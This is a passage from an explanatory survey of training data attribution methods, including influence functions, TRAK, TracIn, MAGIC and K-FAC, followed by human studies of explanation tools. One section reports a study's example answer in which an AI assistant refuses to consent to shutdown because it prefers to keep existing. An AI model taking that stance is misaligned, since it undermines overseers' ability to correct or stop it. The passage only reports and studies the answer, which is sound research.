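| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 examples, one at a time, from each network, so the individual figures in the first two columns are unreliable, but the contrast with the last column is clear. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate something other than what people usually want to know. The estimates still help find suspicious examples, because they show which ones the trained network would have to change most to forget. They don't justify telling someone that the model would have decided differently if it had never been trained on a particular example.

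### The part that depends on chance

Even retraining a neural network without an example doesn't give a single value for that example's influence. The starting parameters and the order of the training examples are random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Suppose the probability a model assigns to "spam" varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and removing one message lowers it by 0.001 on average. To measure that effect with a standard error of 0.0005, a researcher would have to train 3,200 models with the message and 3,200 without it.

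Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, divide the expected squared error of an attribution method into two parts:

error = (estimate − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

A better method can reduce the first part, but no attribution to the data can explain the second, because it does not depend on the data. Researchers can average over many training runs, which shows how examples affect the models that a training procedure tends to produce. Or they can fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution. This shows how one particular model would have differed with different training data, but the influential examples might change if the same developer trained the model again.

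### Learning from random subsets

Ilyas, Park and colleagues took the averaging approach in *Datamodels* (2022). They trained many networks on random subsets of the data, then used LASSO to fit a weighted sum with one coefficient per training example. The sum predicts the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. ContextCite also uses LASSO to fit a weighted sum, but over the sentences of a prompt.

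For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they trained 300,000 small ResNets, each on a random half of the images. This would take about a week on a machine with eight graphics processors, and they used the same networks for every prediction they wanted to explain. On new random subsets, the predicted margins correlated with the actual average margins at more than 0.99.

The coefficients also predicted the effects of deliberate changes to the data. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the data) made newly trained networks misclassify the test image. Mislabeling 35 training images had the same effect.

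This way of thinking about attribution also leads to a test for other methods. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, defined the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which researchers compute as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, for example with 1% of the examples missing from each.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for a test example.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attributions of the training examples in the subset.
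4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over the test examples.

A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Because only the ranking counts, a method can score 1 even if its estimates are the wrong size, as they are for the average of 1, 2 and 6.

Datamodels do well on this test, but they require thousands of training runs, which is impractical for most people. Park and colleagues' own method, TRAK, needs only a handful of trained networks. It approximates each network by a weighted sum whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output. This turns the problem into logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier for which statisticians already had a good formula for estimating the effect of removing a training example. TRAK then compresses the gradients with a random projection,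 which roughly preserves how similar they are, and applies the formula. Finally, it averages the results over the networks and sets small attributions to zero. On average, TRAK scored about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Park and colleagues also tested TRAK on CLIP, a type of model that matches photographs with captions. One target caption described "a couple of animals" walking on grass. The most similar training examples showed giraffes, while TRAK selected examples whose captions contained the same phrase, whether or not the picture showed giraffes. Across 100 captioned photographs, removing TRAK's selections and retraining weakened the match between photograph and caption much more than removing the most similar examples did.

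### TracIn: adding up the steps of training

Other methods follow the training run. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn. In TracIn's ideal form, the training program uses one example at a time and records how much each step reduces the loss on the prediction being explained. An example's influence is the sum of the reductions in the steps that used it. The influences of all examples add up to the total reduction in that loss during training, much as integrated gradients add up to the total change in score.

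In practice, developers do not know in advance which predictions they will have to explain, so TracIn works from checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η · ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

The sum runs over the checkpoints, z is the training example, z′ is the example being explained, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that reduces the loss on z also reduces the loss on z′. TracIn does not need the Hessian, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

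*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) distinguishes TracIn from leave-one-out retraining. Leave-one-out retraining changes the training set, while TracIn keeps it fixed and divides the changes made during training among the examples. The difference matters most when the data contain duplicates. Suppose a developer trains the spam filter as s = a·x1·x2 + b·x3, with both parameters starting at 0, on three messages. Two identical messages contain "free" and "prize" and have a target score of 2. The third contains only "click" and has a target of 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the prediction to explain is the score of a new message with "free" and "prize".

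With a learning rate of ½, the first copy moves a from 0 to 1 and reduces the loss on the new message from 2 to 0.5. The second copy moves a to 1.5 and reduces the loss to 0.125. If the program keeps using the messages in the same order until a reaches 2, the first copy's reductions total 1.6 and the second's 0.4.

| Method | First copy | Second copy | "Click" message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0 | 0 | 0 |
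| Influence function | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Datamodel, each message kept with probability ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ideal TracIn | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first three rows measure effects on the score, and the last measures the reduction in loss. Removing one copy changes nothing, because training on the other still sets a to 2. Removing both would make the new message score 0. The datamodel gives the copies equal credit, which correctly predicts the effect of removing both but not of removing one. Ideal TracIn gives more credit to whichever copy came first. The checkpoint version gives them equal credit, because identical messages have identical gradients at every checkpoint.

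To evaluate TracIn, Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Predicting the effect of retraining is a different task, and on the LDS, which measures it, Park and colleagues found that TracIn did far worse than TRAK.

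### Unrolling the training run

TracIn credits an example with the immediate effect of each step, but later steps can undo that effect. Unrolling follows it to the end of training. With a single parameter, a step that uses example z moves the parameter by −η·g, where g is the gradient of the loss on z. Without that step, the parameter would be higher by η·g. If the loss has curvature h, each later step multiplies this difference by 1 − η·h, so after k more steps it is

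η · g · (1 − η·h)ᵏ

After 20 steps, 12% of the difference remains if η·h is 0.1, and 98% remains if it is 0.001. For a network with many parameters, the whole Hessian replaces h at each step.

This also shows how unrolling relates to the influence function. If example z contributes equally to every step, its total effect over K steps is proportional to

g · (1 − (1 − η·h)ᴷ) / h

In a very long training run, this effect approaches g/h, which is the influence function's H⁻¹·∇L for one parameter. In a short run, the effect has not reached that limit in directions with little curvature. With η·h = 0.001 and 100 steps, it is less than a tenth of what the influence function predicts. Unrolling accounts for the number of steps, so it works for networks that stopped training early.

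Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported that the largest network anyone had applied it to had 300,000 parameters. The paper's approximation, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much computation as a comparable influence function, and the researchers used it on networks with up to 120 million parameters. SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier methods did, especially for networks whose training had stopped early or had gone through several stages on different data.

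### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole run

In April 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom showed that exact calculation was possible for much larger models. Their method, MAGIC, treats the entire training run as one long function that takes in a weight for each training example and returns the model's output. It computes the gradient of this function with respect to the weights, in the same way that backpropagation works back through the layers of a network:

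1. Start with the gradient of the output with respect to the final parameters.
2. Go back one training step and recover the parameters and the examples used at that point.
3. Record how the weight of each of those examples affected the output through this step.
4. Carry the gradient back to the parameters before the step, and repeat until the beginning of the run.

Each example's influence is the sum of its recorded effects. MAGIC saves some states and recomputes the others to avoid storing them all. It predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their influences.

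Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained with the same starting parameters and data order. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while the best earlier method had 0.25. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC (an influence function with an approximate Hessian) had the wrong order of magnitude.

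Part of the gap between TRAK and MAGIC arises because the test concerns a single training run. TRAK estimates an average over runs, so it cannot predict what is peculiar to one run, whereas MAGIC uses the full record of that run. Explaining a particular model's decision also means explaining the effects of a single run, so MAGIC is more suitable for this purpose if the developer has kept the record.

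MAGIC's influences are still rates of change at the original weights, so its predictions get worse as more data is removed, and they were clearly less accurate when 20% was missing. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Training for a few hundred steps before starting the calculation can fix this, but MAGIC then cannot measure the influence of the data used in those steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which checked MAGIC's scores by retraining in the same data order, also found that their validity depends on the training recipe.

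Finally, MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every prediction, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One CIFAR-10 prediction takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long. But their computation hardly rises with more predictions, while explaining all 10,000 test images with MAGIC would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to recover the influences for many predictions together instead.

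### Where the errors come from

Methods that follow the training run can still go wrong if they assume the wrong training procedure. In May 2026, Deng, Hu and colleagues pointed out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that most such methods assume plain gradient descent. Developers usually train with AdamW, which also uses gradients from earlier steps and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived an unrolling formula for AdamW and compared it with the standard one. To get the ground truth, they left an example out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run, and measured the change in loss. The table shows each formula's rank correlation with this ground truth for networks that classified handwritten digits.

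| Network | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Plain network | 0.0001 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Plain network | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network | 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Convolutional network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

The AdamW formula did better in every case, including tests on two language models, but the learning rate often mattered more than the choice of formula. Most of the remaining error came from treating each step's response to a small change as linear. Larger steps make this approximation worse, and the errors accumulate until the end of the run. For examples used in the last few steps, the rankings within a batch were nearly perfect at all three learning rates. Attributions are therefore least reliable for examples used early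 in a long run. Lowering the learning rate would make attributions more accurate but would also produce a different model.

These low correlations do not contradict MAGIC's results, because Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC. They measured the effect of leaving one example out of a single step, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom removed hundreds of images from an entire run and used a training procedure chosen to be smooth. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example from the original run, without retraining the model. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so a program could use them to warn that a particular attribution is unreliable.

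## Influential training examples in language models

Applying the influence function to a language model requires handling a Hessian for billions of parameters and the gradients of a training set that may contain trillions of tokens. MAGIC avoids the Hessian but needs a backward pass through the whole training run for every answer. Researchers who study pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, have therefore mostly used approximate influence functions.

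### Shrinking the Hessian

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and takes advantage of how a layer's gradients are built. If a weight connects input i to output j, its gradient at one token is aᵢ·gⱼ, where aᵢ is the value of the input and gⱼ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The curvature for two weights, one from i to j and one from k to l, depends on the average product of their gradients. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and the output gradients vary independently, so this average splits in two:

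average(aᵢ·gⱼ·aₖ·gₗ) ≈ average(aᵢ·aₖ) × average(gⱼ·gₗ)

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC stores only two tables of a million entries each, one for each average on the right-hand side, and inverts them separately. EK-FAC keeps the directions these tables define but goes through the data once more to measure the curvature along each one.

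*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar. This method compresses each gradient with a random projection, as TRAK does, and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. It also scales all gradients to the same length so that a few texts with very large gradients do not dominate every ranking.

### Why most studies score only a sample

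The program still has to compute a gradient for every training text it scores. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out that ranking all the pretraining data for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining itself. They scored a sample of 5 million passages (about 2.5 billion tokens). A sample of this size from a trillion training tokens would have a 1 in 400 chance of including the most influential passage.

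Chang and colleagues scored all 365 million passages in the training set of a model with 8 billion parameters, but this set contained only 160 billion tokens.

Model size is less of an obstacle than it was. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can store a layer's inputs and output gradients without multiplying them out. For a text of 512 tokens and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. The software ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors, although each run scored only 512 training texts.

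### Shared words and shared themes

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million. In one test, they examined an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, because it would prefer to continue existing.

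For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the answer but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. These texts shared few words with the answer but had similar themes.

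Influence was usually spread over many texts, which suggests that the models were not simply repeating a few memorised passages. Surprisingly, a text had a significant estimated influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For example, if a prompt mentions France and the answer is "Paris", a text that mentions Paris before France would have almost no influence.

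Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the penalised adjustment that Bae and colleagues defined, not against retraining, so their results don't show that the assistant would have agreed to a shutdown if it hadn't been trained on the scene with Hal. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and left out fine-tuning, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

### Facts and procedures

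Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They gave 40 questions of each kind to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

Passages that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. Most factual questions had their own influential passages. The overlap in influential passages mostly disappeared for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, although some of the overlap seemed to come from how the models formatted their steps.

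For factual questions, the 500 most influential passages included the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For mathematical questions, they included the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The sample did contain such answers, because Ruis and colleagues found the result of a reasoning step in passages outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. Explanations of the method ranked highly instead. A formula or program for computing a slope was among the top 100 passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

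Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned general procedures. They acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on rare texts missing from the sample. This seems unlikely for sums with small numbers, but a sample cannot rule it out.

### When keyword search does better

A training text can influence an answer without stating the fact in it. A simple search may be better at finding texts that do state the fact. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 beat TrackStar at finding training texts that state a given fact, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*. In 2022, Akyurek and colleagues had found that BM25 also beat TracIn at tracing facts to training texts.

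This would not count against influence methods if the texts they found had a greater effect on the model. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small model trained on Wikipedia in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They took the ten top-ranked passages for each of 25 generated sentences, trained the finished model on them for one more step, and measured how much the sentence's probability changed in either direction. The average change was 57% for BM25's passages, 8.9% for TrackStar's and 8.8% for random passages.

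The paper's own method, DABGO, reached 78%. It reverses the usual question of how training passages affect a generated sentence. It briefly trains the model on the sentence, once to make it more likely and once to make it less likely, then selects the training passages whose loss differs most between the two versions of the model.

The test favours passages that resemble the sentence, since training on a near copy will change the sentence's probability whether or not that copy mattered in the original run. Berdoz and colleagues also took a second model, trained on novels and other books, and retrained it without the selected passages. Removing the passages selected by DABGO raised the loss more than removing those selected by BM25 or TrackStar, but this check covered only four generated sentences.

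### Removing a property and looking for it

None of these studies established beforehand which texts an answer depended on. Sindlinger and colleagues did so in November 2026, in an experiment with four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and find the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
3. Keep the test questions that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
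4. For each of these questions, count how many of the ten most influential sentences have the property.

The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and a model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. They ranked 5 million training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. The last column of the table shows the precision of the best influence method, which is the share of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern.

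| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, pattern removed | Precision in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | at most 51% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | at most 51% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

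Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so removing the sentences eliminated three of the four abilities. The filtered model still did well on the fourth, "there are", perhaps because the filter had missed some sentences. The 86% is therefore based on at most 87 of the 1,000 pairs, the ones the filtered model got wrong.

K-FAC was the best influence method for all four patterns. Gradient similarity without correction for curvature was the weakest method overall. BM25 found sentences with "himself" and similar words with 100% precision, because the correct and incorrect sentences differed only in that word. It matched K-FAC on questions with "which" and did worse on the other two patterns.

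Sindlinger and colleagues no longer found these patterns reliably for "anymore" and "himself" when they ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, without comparing it with the incorrect one. Someone who asks why a model wrote a particular sentence usually has no such counterpart to compare it with.

The facts linked two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. A fact counted as known if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. The researchers removed every sentence that named both entities, and any sentence that named only one of them if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. Precision was at most 35% for a model trained on a general collection of texts and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. This is still far above chance. If 100 of the 5 million sentences name both entities, a random selection would have a precision of 0.002%.

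### Errors or indirect causes

Most of the sentences that counted as misses were still related to the fact. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Others stated the same relation without the right answer, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany for a question about the capital of France.

These sentences may have been real causes. A language model has no parameter reserved for one pair of words, so every mention of Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer in general, and such mentions are far more common than sentences that name both Paris and France. In the spam filter with parameters a and b, however, a message that contains only "free" has no influence on the score of a message with "free" and "prize", because a changes only when both words are present.

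The retraining results support this. The Wikipedia model correctly answered questions on about 660 of the facts that its training data supported. After retraining without the sentences about those facts, it got 261 of them wrong but still got about 400 right. It must have drawn those 400 answers from other evidence, unless the filter missed sentences that used unusual names for the entities.

The precision figure also counts sentences that mention only a rare entity as misses, because only sentences that name both entities count as hits. The researchers removed both kinds of sentence together before the retrained model lost the fact, so the retraining cannot show which kind mattered.

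Other misses look like errors. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention in a very short text too much weight.

Removing the indirect examples and retraining the model would show whether they affect its behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues that did this for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences, so at least for grammar, some indirect examples do affect the model's behavior.

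### Influence on a concept

Much of a long answer has nothing to do with the behaviour someone wants to explain. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that advised a user on taking violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food.

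Concept influence replaces the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of

v · h(x)

where h(x) is the model's hidden state for the answer x, and v is a direction in the model's internal space that represents a concept, such as "evil". The product measures how strongly the concept is present. For the revenge answer, this method found training texts about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

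Kowal and colleagues compared concept influence with ordinary influence functions on four fine-tuning datasets. Half the examples in each dataset were deliberately harmful, such as bad medical advice. The researchers removed the examples each method ranked highest, fine-tuned the model again and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. Removing the examples chosen by concept influence lowered the rating more on all four datasets.

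A simpler version computes v · h for each training example and needs no gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence, but sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were mathematical mistakes. Both versions explain a tendency that the researcher chose in advance, so they can miss other causes of a particular answer.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

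In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the weight of influential examples has the predicted effect in four language models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They looked for fine-tuning examples that affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. One example with a strong negative score paired a question about whether two pieces of music were similar, "or not something you know", with an answer that compared them anyway.

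They selected 2.5% of the examples from one end of the ranking, then deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, and fine-tuned the model again with the data in the same order. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers as refusals made the models decline more often, and rewriting them as confident answers made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

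The same happened with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows one model's safety score on the HarmBench collection, where higher is better. Without any changes, the score was 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Predicted to support refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Answers rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
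| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the examples that supposedly supported refusal slightly lowered the score, and doubling the weight of those that supposedly weakened refusal raised it. Only rewriting the answers so that they complied had a large effect, and this effect was largest for the examples predicted to support refusal.

Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that influence scores find examples worth changing. But a rewritten answer teaches the model something new, so its effect does not show that the original example caused the behaviour. Deleting or upweighting the original example tests that causal claim more directly, and here neither method supported it. The removals by Kowal and colleagues may have worked better because their datasets contained so many harmful examples. In ordinary data, many other examples may teach the same behaviour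 as the few that researchers delete.

### How far the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Each method ranked the same 1,000 training texts. Rankings from different families had little in common, and this varied little between models.

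The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two texts another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and methods based on embeddings.

Even the agreement within families may be weaker than it looks. Simple gradients and Hessian-corrected gradients predicted each other well in this test, although their rankings had almost no correlation on average. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that such methods can agree on pairs of texts while disagreeing on the whole ranking. But the test fits a separate rule for each query, and that rule can reverse the order, so exactly opposite rankings count as perfectly predictable. The two methods may therefore have agreed on some queries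 and contradicted each other on others.

### Searching for the same words

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for the longest passages that match part of a model's answer word for word, then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them. It does not estimate how much those documents influenced the answer. The search uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving this list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. The tool can therefore search the full training set, whereas most influence studies use a sample.

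Exact matching can fail when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) used it to trace code to its source after renaming the variables. It worked well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a competing method because each new name interrupted the match. Exact matching would also miss the scene with Hal, and the Spanish and Portuguese passages that Ruis and colleagues found among the most influential for some factual questions.

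The matches may also lie outside the part of the answer that someone wants to explain. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a language model's moral judgements. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision, though the decision was probably the shortest part.

An OLMoTrace match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model's output depended on the matching document. If a thousand documents contain the same phrase, OLMoTrace can find any of them, but deleting one probably wouldn't change the output.

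## What people can do with these explanations

Researchers can check whether an explanation matches the model by deleting words or retraining the network, but they need tests with people to find out whether anyone can use the explanation. In these tests, participants predict a model's decisions, spot its mistakes or judge whether it is fit for use, and researchers measure how much explanations help. Several large experiments from 2020 to 2024 used classifiers much weaker than current models, but the explanation methods they tested, including LIME, Grad-CAM and anchors, are still in use.

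### Predicting what a model will do

People who understand how a model works should be able to predict its output on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 answers about two classifiers. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

The students saw 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. Next they saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In another version, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted its output for an altered copy, before and after seeing an explanation of the original. Unlike participants in the earlier test of anchors, they had to answer every question. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so guessing the true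 answer gave no advantage.

Without explanations, the students were right 62.7% of the time for film reviews and 70.7% for income. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| A similar typical example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Changes that lead to a different decision | −1.9 | +5.3 |
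| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only the gain from LIME on the income data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the answers by type of test, typical examples also helped significantly with altered copies. That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. But the margins of error were 9 to 13 points, so the study could have missed moderate benefits. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, but these ratings did not predict whether the students would answer correctly.

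In one of the failures, the model classified a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". The altered copy replaced that word and two others, and the prediction changed to negative. The anchor could not help here because an anchor applies only to reviews that contain its words.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test of saliency maps with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. Some participants also saw one kind of saliency map while studying, and others saw none. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out in a photograph, produced without the model, in case any map at all made people pay more attention.

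The models distinguished between huskies and wolves, between two families of leaves, and between two species of fox. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests, where guessing would give 50%.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Produced without the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
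| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and Grad-CAM's broad bright regions made this easy to see. For leaves, which differ in their veins and edges, plain gradients and SmoothGrad worked best. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows which part of the image mattered to the classification, but not what about that part mattered. If a map highlights the ears of both species, a person still doesn't know which ear shape goes with which answer. In support of this, they found that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike for the foxes than in the other two tasks. But with only three tasks, some other difference between them could also explain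 the result.

Scores on the deletion test did not predict which maps would help people, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores. A map can accurately mark the pixels a model used and still be too scattered for a person to learn a rule from.

Testing one method on one task cost Colin and colleagues about $50, but some researchers now replace the human participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model may score well whatever the explanation contains if it can already guess what the other model will answer.

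### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Someone who relies on a model mainly needs to know when it is wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies on this question in *HIVE*, with 50 online participants each. They compared Grad-CAM with three self-explaining models: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of an image, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare regions with patches of training images.

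In one task, Kim and colleagues showed participants a single prediction about a photograph of a bird, along with its explanation, and asked whether the prediction was correct. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
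| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already thinks. But no group judged predictions without explanations, so the figures don't show how much the explanations contributed.

In another task, participants saw four possible answers, each with its own heat map, and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. In those cases, the maps were more useful for identifying the answer the model had chosen, which participants did 53.6% of the time.

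The participants nevertheless valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones such as autonomous driving. If explanations don't help people catch errors, this preference could lead them to choose a worse model for high-risk uses.

### Deciding with a model's advice

When a model gives advice and a person makes the final decision, the two together should ideally do better than either alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that in each of them the model did better by itself than with a person. For example, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone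 was right 87.0% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the model was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person, because no automatic method produced reasonable ones.

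On beer reviews, participants working alone were 82% accurate and the model was 84% accurate. Participants who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights for the predicted answer reached 88%, a difference that was not significant. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

This average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people became more likely to accept its advice whether or not it was correct. This is called over-reliance. The model was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 would cancel a loss of about five on the 8. The same change would be harmful where wrong advice does much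 more harm than right advice does good.

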